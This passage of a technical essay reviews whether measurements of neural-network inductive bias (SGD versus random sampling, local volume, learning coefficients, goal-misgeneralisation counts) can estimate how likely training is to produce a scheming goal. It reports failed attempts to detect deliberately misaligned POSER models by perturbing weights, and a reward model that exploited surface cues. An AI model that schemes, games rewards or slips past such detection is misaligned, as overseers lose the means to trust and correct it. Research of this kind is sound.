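The optimiser still mattered. With Adam (a popular variant of SGD) and cross-entropy loss, test error rose from 1.13% when each step used 32 images to 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the step size lowered the error at 512 images to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better. The architecture and its prior were the same throughout, so P_B cannot explain why the error more than doubled with cross-entropy.

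Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order because they want to explain why networks generalise at all, when nearly all the functions that fit the data generalise badly. A factor of two is trivial for that question, next to 30 orders of magnitude, but it matters for the odds between goals. Moving from a 5% to a 25% probability of scheming changes the odds by a factor of about six, and the probabilities under training and under random sampling could differ by a factor of ten even in the best case.

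The agreement also broke down when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The labellings found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD found nearly all the labellings that random sampling favoured, but also a great many that random sampling hardly ever produced. Test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process, so random sampling generalised better. Mingard and colleagues' explanation is that noisy labels flatten the posterior, and that SGD follows differences in volume when they are enormous, while other influences matter more when they are modest. Consistent with this, enlarging a clean training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images brought the two methods into closer agreement.

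Agreement on common functions also gives little evidence about rare ones. In the main experiment, about 23,000 trained networks, or 2.3% of SGD's probability, had labellings that never came up in a million random draws. Counting cannot show whether random weights would produce them once in ten million draws or once in 10^20. For labellings with many errors, Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that P_SGD falls as steeply as P_B.

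The test images pose a further difficulty because they came from the same collection as the training images. Critics have replied that two learners that both fit a collection will naturally agree on further examples from it. Mingard answers that this agreement is unsurprising only to someone who already assumes that SGD adds little bias. Even so, the method would count two models as one function if they differed only in situations missing from the test set.

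### Predicting what small networks learn

Networks that compute Boolean functions allow a check that does not depend on infinite width, because researchers can estimate their prior by sampling. In their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues used the prior over complexity, P(K), to predict how complex a trained network's function would be:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

Here m is the number of training rows, and ε(K) is the share of all 128 rows on which a function of complexity K disagrees with the target. The second factor is the chance that such a function fits m randomly chosen rows. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the rows fits 32 of them about 3% of the time, and 64 of them about 0.1% of the time. More data therefore concentrates the prediction on functions about as complex as the target. The researchers calculated ε(K) from the five most accurate functions at each level of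 complexity, and using one or fifty instead hardly changed the result.

They then trained networks from 1,000 combinations of starting weights and training set, for three targets and several values of m. The formula captured the main trends, both for tanh networks with the usual strong bias towards simplicity and for those with large weights and a weaker bias. The second case is more informative because SGD's results changed when the prior did. But the test compares only the totals for each level of complexity, so SGD could find one function much more often than another of equal complexity without affecting the match.

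### Guess and Check

A more direct approach is to drop gradients altogether. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight at random, redrawing them all until the network classified every training example correctly. This procedure, which they call Guess and Check, needs no Gaussian process and works on networks of ordinary width. Its drawback is the number of draws it can take. A coin-flipping classifier fits 32 two-class examples about once in four billion tries, so the training sets had between 2 and 32 images.

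The network, a small convolutional design called LeNet, had more than 10,000 weights, enough to fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet networks found by guessing weights had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, training finds each kind of solution roughly in proportion to the parameter space it fills, and solutions that generalise well fill more of it.

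According to *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides on this work, the match appears only when the compared networks have similar training losses after rescaling. Without that grouping, SGD would do "much much better" than guessing, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent match to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. They fitted LeNet to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks per method. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guessing 82.8%. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the labels are right, leaving SGD almost no gradient to follow. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales the weights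 to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing was unaffected, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant does not change the labels it predicts.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the training images, and it improved nearly all of them. With so few images, SGD therefore moves away from typical solutions towards unusual ones that generalise better, which contradicts the claim that P_SGD and P_B are about equal.

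This result and the 2020 MNIST result can both be correct, because the experiments differed in training set size and in what counted as fitting the data. Guess and Check used 16 training images and accepted a network if each output fell on the right side of the boundary, however narrowly. The MNIST experiment used 10,000 images and a Gaussian process with squared error, which required outputs near +1 or −1 on the training images. SGD also tends to leave a wide margin, so the stricter condition probably made random sampling look more like SGD.

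Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network to separate the two sources of bias. Widening the network improved SGD's accuracy but not that of guessing, so they attributed the gain to SGD. Deepening it lowered the accuracy of guessing, while SGD's stayed the same or fell, so they attributed the drop to the architecture. The pattern held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, but it does not extend to every setting. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model whose layers are matrices multiplied together, guessing falls towards chance as width increases and improves as depth increases.

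### Larger training sets

The experiments that favoured SGD had used a few dozen images at most. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* extended the comparison to 600 images in ten classes, far too many to fit by guessing weights at random. It used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which moves through possible weight settings, changing a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm is more likely to accept moves towards combinations that look rare so far, so it visits common and rare ones about equally often and the estimates settle. The longest run took 645 hours.

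These networks had roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. In the results for the smallest network on MNIST, "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images.

| Training images | Random | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

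Full-batch gradient descent uses all the images at every step. Its lead shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5, and SGD's shrank from 27.4 to 6.7. Most of the other networks showed the same trend, with a few reversals between 300 and 600 images. The paper concludes that SGD's own bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

Error rates show a less consistent trend. In the table, random solutions make 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. For the same network on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. At 600 images, gradient training still led by 5 to 14 points in every network tested. The idea that this lead would vanish with more data is an extrapolation, but it has some support. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* reports that Yang and colleagues (2026),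 working with larger datasets, found many models in which the most common low-loss solutions generalised about as well as SGD's or better. An earlier paper, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), reported very high test accuracy for the most common solutions on a small task with points arranged in spirals.

There is now a proof that random solutions can generalise in networks with continuous weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, suppose that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, explains the data. They then draw weights uniformly from all those that fit n examples in a larger network of width W and depth D. With high probability the error is at most about

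w × d × W × D / n

up to constants and logarithms. The reason is that the small network can sit inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, and these copies fill far more space than the solutions that generalise badly. If a network 10 wide and 3 deep explains the data, and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the bound starts to be useful at some multiple of 300,000 examples, although the large network has about nine million weights.

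Good generalisation therefore doesn't require gradient descent. But the theorem doesn't cover SGD, and two learners can both generalise well and still learn different functions.

### Very wide networks and learned features

The 2020 comparison relied on a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks, so Peleg and Hein object that it does not apply to practical ones. The two kinds of network may differ qualitatively. When an infinitely wide random network has to fit the data, only the distribution of its last layer's weights changes. SGD also changes the earlier layers, and some trained networks develop units that respond to recognisable things such as cars. A very wide random network can imitate a car detector by adding up many random features, but the imitation might behave differently on unfamiliar pictures.

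Mingard replies that learning features makes a network compact but does not improve its inductive bias. With enough random units in the early layers, the last layer can build any function required. A narrow network has too few, so training must adjust its early layers for it to represent the function. On this view, wide and narrow networks would still tend to learn much the same functions. Mingard calls this a conjecture, to be accepted only after rigorously comparing SGD with random sampling at finite width. The 2023 preprint also lists how feature learning improves generalisation among the problems its methods are unlikely to solve.

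The Guess and Check and Wang–Landau experiments used finite-width networks, and both found that SGD generalised better. They don't show that feature learning was the cause, but they remove one reason for confidence in the Gaussian-process result, because the two probabilities match best under the method that leaves feature learning out.

### Does the route matter?

SGD's result may also depend on its path: where it starts, the order in which it sees examples, and what it learns first. P_SGD can still match P_B when single runs depend on their paths, because P_SGD averages over starting points. If half of all runs end at one function and half at another, and the two functions have equal volumes, the probabilities agree even though each run's starting point determined its result. The match fails when runs share a tendency, for instance if nearly all learn the same easy rule first and keep it.

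Physics provides one argument that the path training takes should not matter. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives that gradient descent with random noise at each step samples from a Bayesian posterior after enough time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that this can fail without noise, because it matters whether training time goes to infinity before or after the noise goes to zero. If two valleys are separated by a ridge, a network with even a little noise eventually crosses the ridge many times, and the time it spends in each valley reflects the valley's size. Without noise, it stays in the valley where it began.

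SGD may need far longer to settle than any training run lasts. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and most of their own runs stopped as soon as training error reached zero, which left no time to settle. They prefer an analogy with evolution called the "arrival of the frequent". Random sampling of RNA sequences predicts fairly well which RNA shapes occur in nature, apparently because evolution finds common shapes before rare ones. SGD may likewise find large-volume functions first. This explanation doesn't need a long settling period, but it does require that the search itself not be strongly biased.

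The experiments on starting points give mixed evidence. In Peleg and Hein's test, the scale of the starting weights changed SGD's accuracy by almost 13 points and had no effect on random sampling. But when SGD started from networks that already fit the data, it ended with about the same accuracy and margins as from an ordinary start. The function a network began with therefore had little effect on these measures, though the researchers did not report whether the final labellings were the same.

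### From small classifiers to large models

For cases that nobody has tested directly, Mingard proposes the null hypothesis that architecture is the main source of inductive bias. Changing the architecture usually affects generalisation more than changing the optimiser, and Mingard sees no good reason for SGD's noise to become dominant only in large models. Critics accept that architecture matters more than the choice between Adam and plain SGD, but they expect a larger effect from using local search at all. Comparing one gradient method with another cannot reveal a bias that all gradient methods share. The proposal is a sensible starting point for explaining why networks generalise, but it is a much weaker basis for odds on learned goals, because the measured departures from the random-network prior are as large as the differences in odds that people argue about.

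Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward, does not fit the definitions above. P_B(f | S) assumes a fixed training set, but in reinforcement learning the model's own actions determine what data it gets. Training cannot strengthen an action the model never tries, so the first rewarded behaviour to appear shapes all later training. Extending the result to reinforcement learning would require replacing "fits every example" with a condition on reward, and then showing that repeated runs end at each behaviour with a frequency proportional to its volume, regardless of which behaviour each run discovers first.

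For training to follow the random-network prior in models with billions of weights, further conditions must hold. These models rarely reach zero error on their training data. Training for a particular goal also starts from pretrained weights, so the relevant volumes would be those near the pretrained model. Feature learning at that scale must keep the relative probabilities roughly the same, and the match between training and the prior must extend to situations unlike the training data. The volumes of the competing kinds of function must also differ by much more than a factor of ten, or the batch size and learning rate could determine which kind training produces.

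## Estimating the volume around a trained network

Counting random draws works only for small networks. If a fraction p of all weight settings behaves as required, finding one takes 1/p draws on average, as Bernstein and Yue noted in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021). Even for a small language model, 1/p appears to have hundreds of millions of digits, so no feasible amount of computing would produce the model by chance.

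In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start with a trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. Both worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Belrose also co-wrote the paper that put the chance of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less.

### From random directions to a probability

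The method compares a trained network with copies that have altered weights, using the KL divergence to measure how far apart their output probabilities are on the same inputs. The network's neighbourhood consists of all the weight settings reachable in a straight line from the trained weights before the average divergence passes a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The local volume is the probability that a random draw from the distribution of starting weights lands in this neighbourhood.

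Scherlis and Belrose estimate it in four steps:

1. Pick a random direction away from the trained weights.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Integrate the density of the starting distribution along the line from zero to r, giving each distance x the weight x^(n−1), where n is the number of weights in the network. This factor accounts for the greater room at larger distances.
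4. Average the results over many directions, typically 100.

With a uniform starting distribution, the calculation reduces to

volume = constant × average of rⁿ

They prefer a Gaussian distribution because the neighbourhood around a real network can have infinite volume under a uniform measure. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the output. The Gaussian density falls towards zero at large distances, which keeps the integral finite.

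The exponent n makes the average very hard to estimate. In a network with about 30 million weights, if the radius is 1% longer in one direction than in another, the first direction counts about 10^130,000 times as much. Nearly all of the volume therefore comes from directions with unusually long radii, which random sampling almost never finds.

Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with a million axes, half of them with radius 1 and half with radius 10. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, √10 or about 3.16. A random direction almost always mixes short and long axes about evenly, and the short ones limit its distance to the boundary to about 1.41. A volume estimate based on that distance is too small by a factor of 3.16/1.41 raised to the millionth power, or about 350,000 orders of magnitude. Sampling a few thousand more directions would not help, because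 nearly all of them would reach the boundary at about the same distance.

The estimator is correct on average, but only because extremely rare directions would give enormous values. Scherlis and Belrose warn that in practice its result is very likely to be "millions of orders of magnitude too small". The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so each result is a reliable lower bound, and the larger of two results for the same network is the better one.

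The correction samples flat directions more often by stretching each random direction along the weights that affect behaviour least. It then divides by a matching factor to keep the average correct. For a perfect ellipsoid, the right stretch would make every direction give the exact volume. For large networks, the stretch comes from the Adam optimiser's running record of squared gradients, which indicates how steep the loss is along each weight.

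The correction raised the estimates well above nearly all the uncorrected samples. But a stretch based on the full matrix of curvatures barely helped in a small test network, while one based on only its diagonal worked well. Scherlis and Belrose were surprised by this and could only guess why. No one knows how far the corrected estimates still fall short.

### Two versions of the volume hypothesis

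The volume around a network helps predict what training will produce only if training favours large volumes. In the strong version of the volume hypothesis, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of ending at particular weights depends only on their prior density and their training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Even stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent, would need unrealistically long runs to sample from the posterior. Ordinary SGD does not sample from it even within a single valley of the loss, because it moves the weights towards the minimum much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, and its noise is uneven in a way that does not restore the posterior's spread.

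The basin version makes no claim about where in a valley the weights end up. It holds that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood that contains it. Scherlis and Belrose consider this more realistic. They also split the odds between two low-loss regions, A and B, into two terms:

log odds of A against B = log(volume of A ÷ volume of B) + log(density in A ÷ density in B)

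Density here means how likely an average point in the region is, relative to how likely it was before training. Before training every density is 1, so the second term is zero. If the basin hypothesis held exactly, this term would still be zero at the end. Scherlis and Belrose also state a weaker hypothesis, which requires only that the volume term remain the larger of the two.

That weaker hypothesis would not be enough to calculate the odds between goals. If volume favoured one goal by 50 bits and the density term favoured the other by 49, the hypothesis would hold, but the odds would be only two to one. Calculating the odds also requires the density term, which even precise volume measurements don't provide.

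### What the estimates found

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a local volume of about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

at a cutoff of 0.01 nats. Drawing such a network at random is about as likely as correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

As with the codewords for functions, the negative logarithm of the volume can serve as a description length. For Pythia 31M this is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, while computers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits. Some of the excess may be real, since training can move weights far into the tails of the starting distribution. An estimated volume that was still much too small would also produce an excess.

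The volume fell sharply early in Pythia's training and then declined smoothly. This fits the description-length interpretation, in which a network contains more information as it learns.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image networks with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and the other with an added loss term that encouraged poor performance on a separate "poison" set of images. The poisoned network did well on the ordinary training images but generalised badly. As they had predicted, it had the smaller local volume, with or without the correction. The difference in volume appeared even on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

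This result is encouraging for detecting differences that behaviour in training does not reveal. But the poisoned network had to store wrong answers to many images, which takes far more information than a change of goal might. The poisoned network also had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps.

A network that fills a small volume can still generalise well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) measured regions of low training loss instead of low divergence, and confirmed that poisoning shrinks the volume on standard image datasets. It also compared networks trained on 60,000 correctly labelled handwritten digits with networks trained on just 60 of them, measuring both volumes by the loss on those 60. Both kinds of network fit the 60 digits, but those trained on all 60,000 filled less volume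 and had a test accuracy of 97.7%, against 67.5% for the others.

The pattern was less clear in two small tasks, one with points arranged in spirals and one in modular arithmetic. With enough data, training on these tasks sometimes found regions smaller than the available alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that these smaller regions might be numerous enough to have more total volume than the alternatives, but they did not count them. Similarly, measuring the local volume around one schemer and one intended-goal model would not show how many other regions contain models of each kind.

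### The precision that goals would need

Suppose two goals differ by 50 bits of description length, a size that toy models of goals suggest. If each bit halves the volume, the ratio is 2^50, or about 10^15. The logarithm of Pythia 31M's volume is 3.6 × 10^8 orders of magnitude, so the relevant difference is

15 ÷ (3.6 × 10^8) ≈ 4 × 10^(−8)

or about four parts in a hundred million. The gap of just over eight bits between Carlsmith's starting odds and those of Belrose and Pope would require about seven parts in a billion.

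The measured distances would also need to be very precise. If every radius of one neighbourhood were about a millionth longer than the corresponding radius of another, its volume would be 50 bits larger. The choice of cutoff has an even greater effect. In Pythia 31M, the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so doubling the cutoff would increase the volume by more than four million orders of magnitude.

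Two comparable networks would have the same cutoff, and other errors might also cancel when their volumes are compared. Two models fine-tuned from the same base share most of their structure, and researchers could test both along the same random directions. If both estimates were too low by nearly the same amount, the difference between them could be accurate even though neither estimate was. Fan and colleagues defend relative comparisons with a similar argument. In their experiments, the volumes usually differed by much more than the errors, and the trends were the same with 50 directions as with 500.

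A gap of 50 bits leaves far less room for error. If both estimates were five million orders of magnitude too small, the two shortfalls would have to agree to within about three parts in a million for their difference to be smaller than the gap. The shortfall depends on how unevenly curvature is spread across directions, which probably differs between networks that compute different things. Scherlis and Belrose also worry that a sophisticated correction could favour one network over another, so they always report the uncorrected estimate as well. They suggest that the fast method could be checked against a slower one, which would calculate a volume from a series of Langevin sampling runs. Neither they nor Fan and colleagues tested whether the errors cancel to anywhere near the precision needed to compare goals.

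### Two negative results

EleutherAI followed the original paper with two sets of experiments. The first tested whether local volume tracks the complexity of random networks. The researchers varied the number of layers, the weight scale and the activation function, and estimated volumes for 100 random networks in each configuration. Based on Neural Redshift, they expected larger weights and extra layers to produce more complex functions and therefore smaller volumes, but they found no such relationship.

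Weight scale had no effect, which agrees with the earlier counts for ReLU networks but is hard to reconcile with those for tanh networks.

The same researchers trained networks on modular addition. Volumes generally fell during training but did not predict how well a network learned. ReLU networks and GELU networks (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU) had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks "grokked", meaning they began to generalise long after fitting the training data. The researchers concluded that no single measure of complexity was likely to capture a network's inductive bias.

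The other follow-up tested local volume as a way to detect hidden misbehaviour, a use that Scherlis and Belrose had hoped for. EleutherAI used POSER, a benchmark that includes deliberately misaligned language models. The researchers suspected that small weight changes would alter a model's behaviour more if the model was engaged in deep strategic reasoning, so its local volume would be smaller.

POSER had used a similar method with good results, but it added noise to the signals passing through the network instead of to its weights. EleutherAI reproduced the finding that strong noise of this kind changes the behaviour of misaligned models more than that of aligned models. When EleutherAI changed the weights instead, the misaligned models' behaviour changed slightly less on average than the aligned models' did, and the difference barely separated the two groups. Changing only the layer that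 POSER had used did not help.

They also tried to detect anomalous inputs by calculating a local volume for each input. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random anomalous input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38, a more elaborate version scored 0.57, and the best method based on the network's internal signals scored 0.76.

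The researchers moved to studying how behaviour changes when the training data change, and said they had no plans for further research on local volume. They explained that parameters are "inherently meaningless and uninterpretable" because they compress all the training data together, whereas training examples have meanings that people can read.

Their explanation is plausible but not the only one. The weight tests on POSER used 25 random directions, and an estimator that can be wrong by millions of orders of magnitude could easily miss a difference of a few hundred bits. The experiments do not show whether a misaligned goal leaves volume unchanged or changes it by too little to detect. Either way, the current method cannot be used to estimate the odds of one goal over another.

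### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning, offers another measure of the space around a trained network. Local volume is the size of a region at one chosen cutoff. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance ε tightens:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The full formula also includes a logarithmic factor. Each halving of the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the best loss.

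If a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², the low-loss region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The region is then a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. In a network with d weights, λ is d/2 when the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum, and each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers λ.

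Under the theory, λ determines which of two solutions a Bayesian learner comes to prefer. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the formula for two solutions, A and B, with equal loss on n training examples:

log odds of A against B ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) × log n

With a million examples, a difference of 2.5 in λ gives odds of (10^6)^2.5 = 10^15, the same 50 bits as before. Published estimates of λ for language models are in the hundreds, so detecting this difference would require measuring λ to within about 1%. That is a much looser requirement than four parts in a hundred million, but the formula omits terms that do not grow with n, including the constant c, so two regions can shrink at the same rate and still differ enormously in size.

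The estimates are also uncertain. Researchers usually estimate λ by running Langevin dynamics near the trained weights and measuring the average rise in loss. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. As an independent check, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values and recorded the smallest number that kept a model's loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with estimated λ (R² = 0.98), so the estimates seem to contain real information about compressibility.

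The absolute size of these estimates is harder to trust. Urdshals and colleagues consider it a problem that the estimates are in the hundreds for models with anywhere from millions to billions of weights, and that they change with a temperature setting that should in principle not matter. Researchers know the exact value for few large networks, mainly ones with purely linear layers. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared sampling methods on linear networks of up to about 100 million weights and found that methods with adaptive step sizes did best.

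The two approaches also disagree about Pythia. In Scherlis and Belrose's measurements, its volume changed with the cutoff in a way that implies a λ of n/2, or about 15 million for the 31M model. They suggest the gap arises because they measured divergence instead of training loss, or because they used a Gaussian prior.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a further difficulty. The researchers examined all 144 components of Pythia-1B (its attention heads and the processing blocks between them) at 154 training checkpoints. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Restraining the sampler tightly enough to preserve the predictions made its samples reflect only the restraint. Where predictions did stay the same, the number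 of directions that counted as constrained kept growing as the measurement became more sensitive, with no natural cutoff. The value of λ therefore depends partly on the scale at which researchers choose to measure it.

Such measurements can still be informative at a fixed scale. On a bracket-matching task, Ji and colleagues found that ranking components by estimated λ gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of switching each one off (a rank correlation of 0.64). The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used a related measure, how a model's components respond to small shifts in the data, to sort the patterns Pythia-14M had learned into 510 interpretable clusters. About half of the clusters matched features found by a different method. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used the same kind of measure to reweight the training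 data of a reward model that had learned to exploit surface cues. None of this work estimates the odds that training will produce one goal rather than another.

In the closest experiment, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are properly nested. Their training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, so a network could get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. They estimated how each training example affected λ for each rule, added examples designed to favor one rule over the other, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

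With the original data, the networks correctly rejected an average of 31% of the omitted strings, because most of them had learned to count. Examples that raised λ for nesting reduced the average to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. Another set of examples, meant to raise λ for counting, increased the average to 49.7%. These examples lowered λ for both rules, but more so for nesting, so they still shifted the balance toward nesting as intended.

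Both shifts agree with the theory's prediction that learners prefer the solution with lower λ. They do not prove that λ was the cause, since examples that are awkward for one rule could also slow SGD's progress towards it. Wang and Murfet describe the match between SGD and the Bayesian posterior as a hypothesis, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts what gradient descent selects. Wang and Murfet did not need to answer this question to find out how common each rule was in the bracket experiment, because they could test the trained networks directly.

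## Experiments that record which goal was learned

Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks and tested each one to see how many had learned to count brackets. The same approach works for goals. Researchers build a training environment in which pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward, train many agents there, and then move them to situations where the two goals require different actions. The share of agents that pursue each goal estimates how often that kind of training produces it. This estimate doesn't require measuring a prior or assuming that SGD follows it.

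A "goal" in these experiments is a pattern of behaviour, so an agent has the goal of fetching coins if it goes to coins wherever they are. Researchers disagree about whether such a pattern should be called a goal.

### Running right instead of fetching the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. An agent therefore earned the same reward whether its goal was to fetch the coin or to run to the right-hand end.

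When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that only runs right will sometimes touch a coin by accident, so the researchers also measured how often agents would touch an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level touched visible coins more often than that, so these agents did not ignore the coin completely.

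Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced misgeneralisation, and higher shares reduced it further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level, and its agent went for coins wherever they were.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. The share needed for agents to learn the intended goal differed between games. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of levels. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%, but one in which the cheese usually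 lay on a dish needed only about 1%.

A theorem in the same paper explains how a wrong goal can survive some contrary evidence. Suppose the best possible score on each level is at most 1, and a share α of the levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best average score, the wrong goal can survive whenever

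α ≤ ε

By contrast, in the Bayesian calculation with eight-row tables, one contradicting example reduced a function's probability to zero. The theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, and whether it happens depends on the inductive bias.

Which goal the agent learns also depends on how training selects its levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. In the corner game, all of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals. In the game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

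Even a clear result can leave the learned goal ambiguous. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall instead of just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. Agents reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward and guides training, gave its highest predictions just in front of the wall. The part that chose actions had therefore generalised differently from the critic.

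### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This percentage measures how consistently a trained agent chooses during testing, and is weak evidence of how often new training runs would produce the same preference.

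In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this second question. They first found a flaw in the original test. Agents saw a shrunken version of the maze, and the shrinking made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They fixed this by using small mazes and pure colours, which also cut each training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes.

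For most settings, they trained 100 agents and tested each on 1,000 new mazes. The 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training mazes. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching one object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most agents again strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. All the agents had received the same kind of training, and most were still good at reaching objects.

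Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how computers encode colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at only the red channel or only the green one. An agent that relies on red can't see a green line, so it goes for the gem. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, agents that had trained on yellow lines split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. That choice explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line.

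The explanation is incomplete. Another 100 agents learned to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel was useful. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected all of them to generalise in the same way, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain the split.

Other agents have generalised by shape more than by colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, some in one stage and others in two stages with different targets. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. If each object has a score, the model they fitted is

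P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to some of the object pairs predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so their choices were fairly consistent even though training had never required them to choose between such objects. Agents also continued to favor features of their first target after a second stage of training on a different target.

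Brown and Young used only one seed for each training sequence, so their results do not show how often retraining would change an agent's preferences, though many of the sequences were close variants. They also built a model of how training on one object raises the value of similar ones. The model, fitted to one-stage agents, predicted the preferences of two-stage agents well. But they estimated the strength of each feature from the agents' choices, so the model does not test whether simpler features influence preferences more.

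### What a count can establish

A frequency over training runs estimates the optimiser probability directly, with "earns high reward" in place of "fits every training example". Suppose a goal appears in a fraction p of runs. The chance that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

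| Independent runs, none showing the goal | 95% upper bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 512 | 0.58% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

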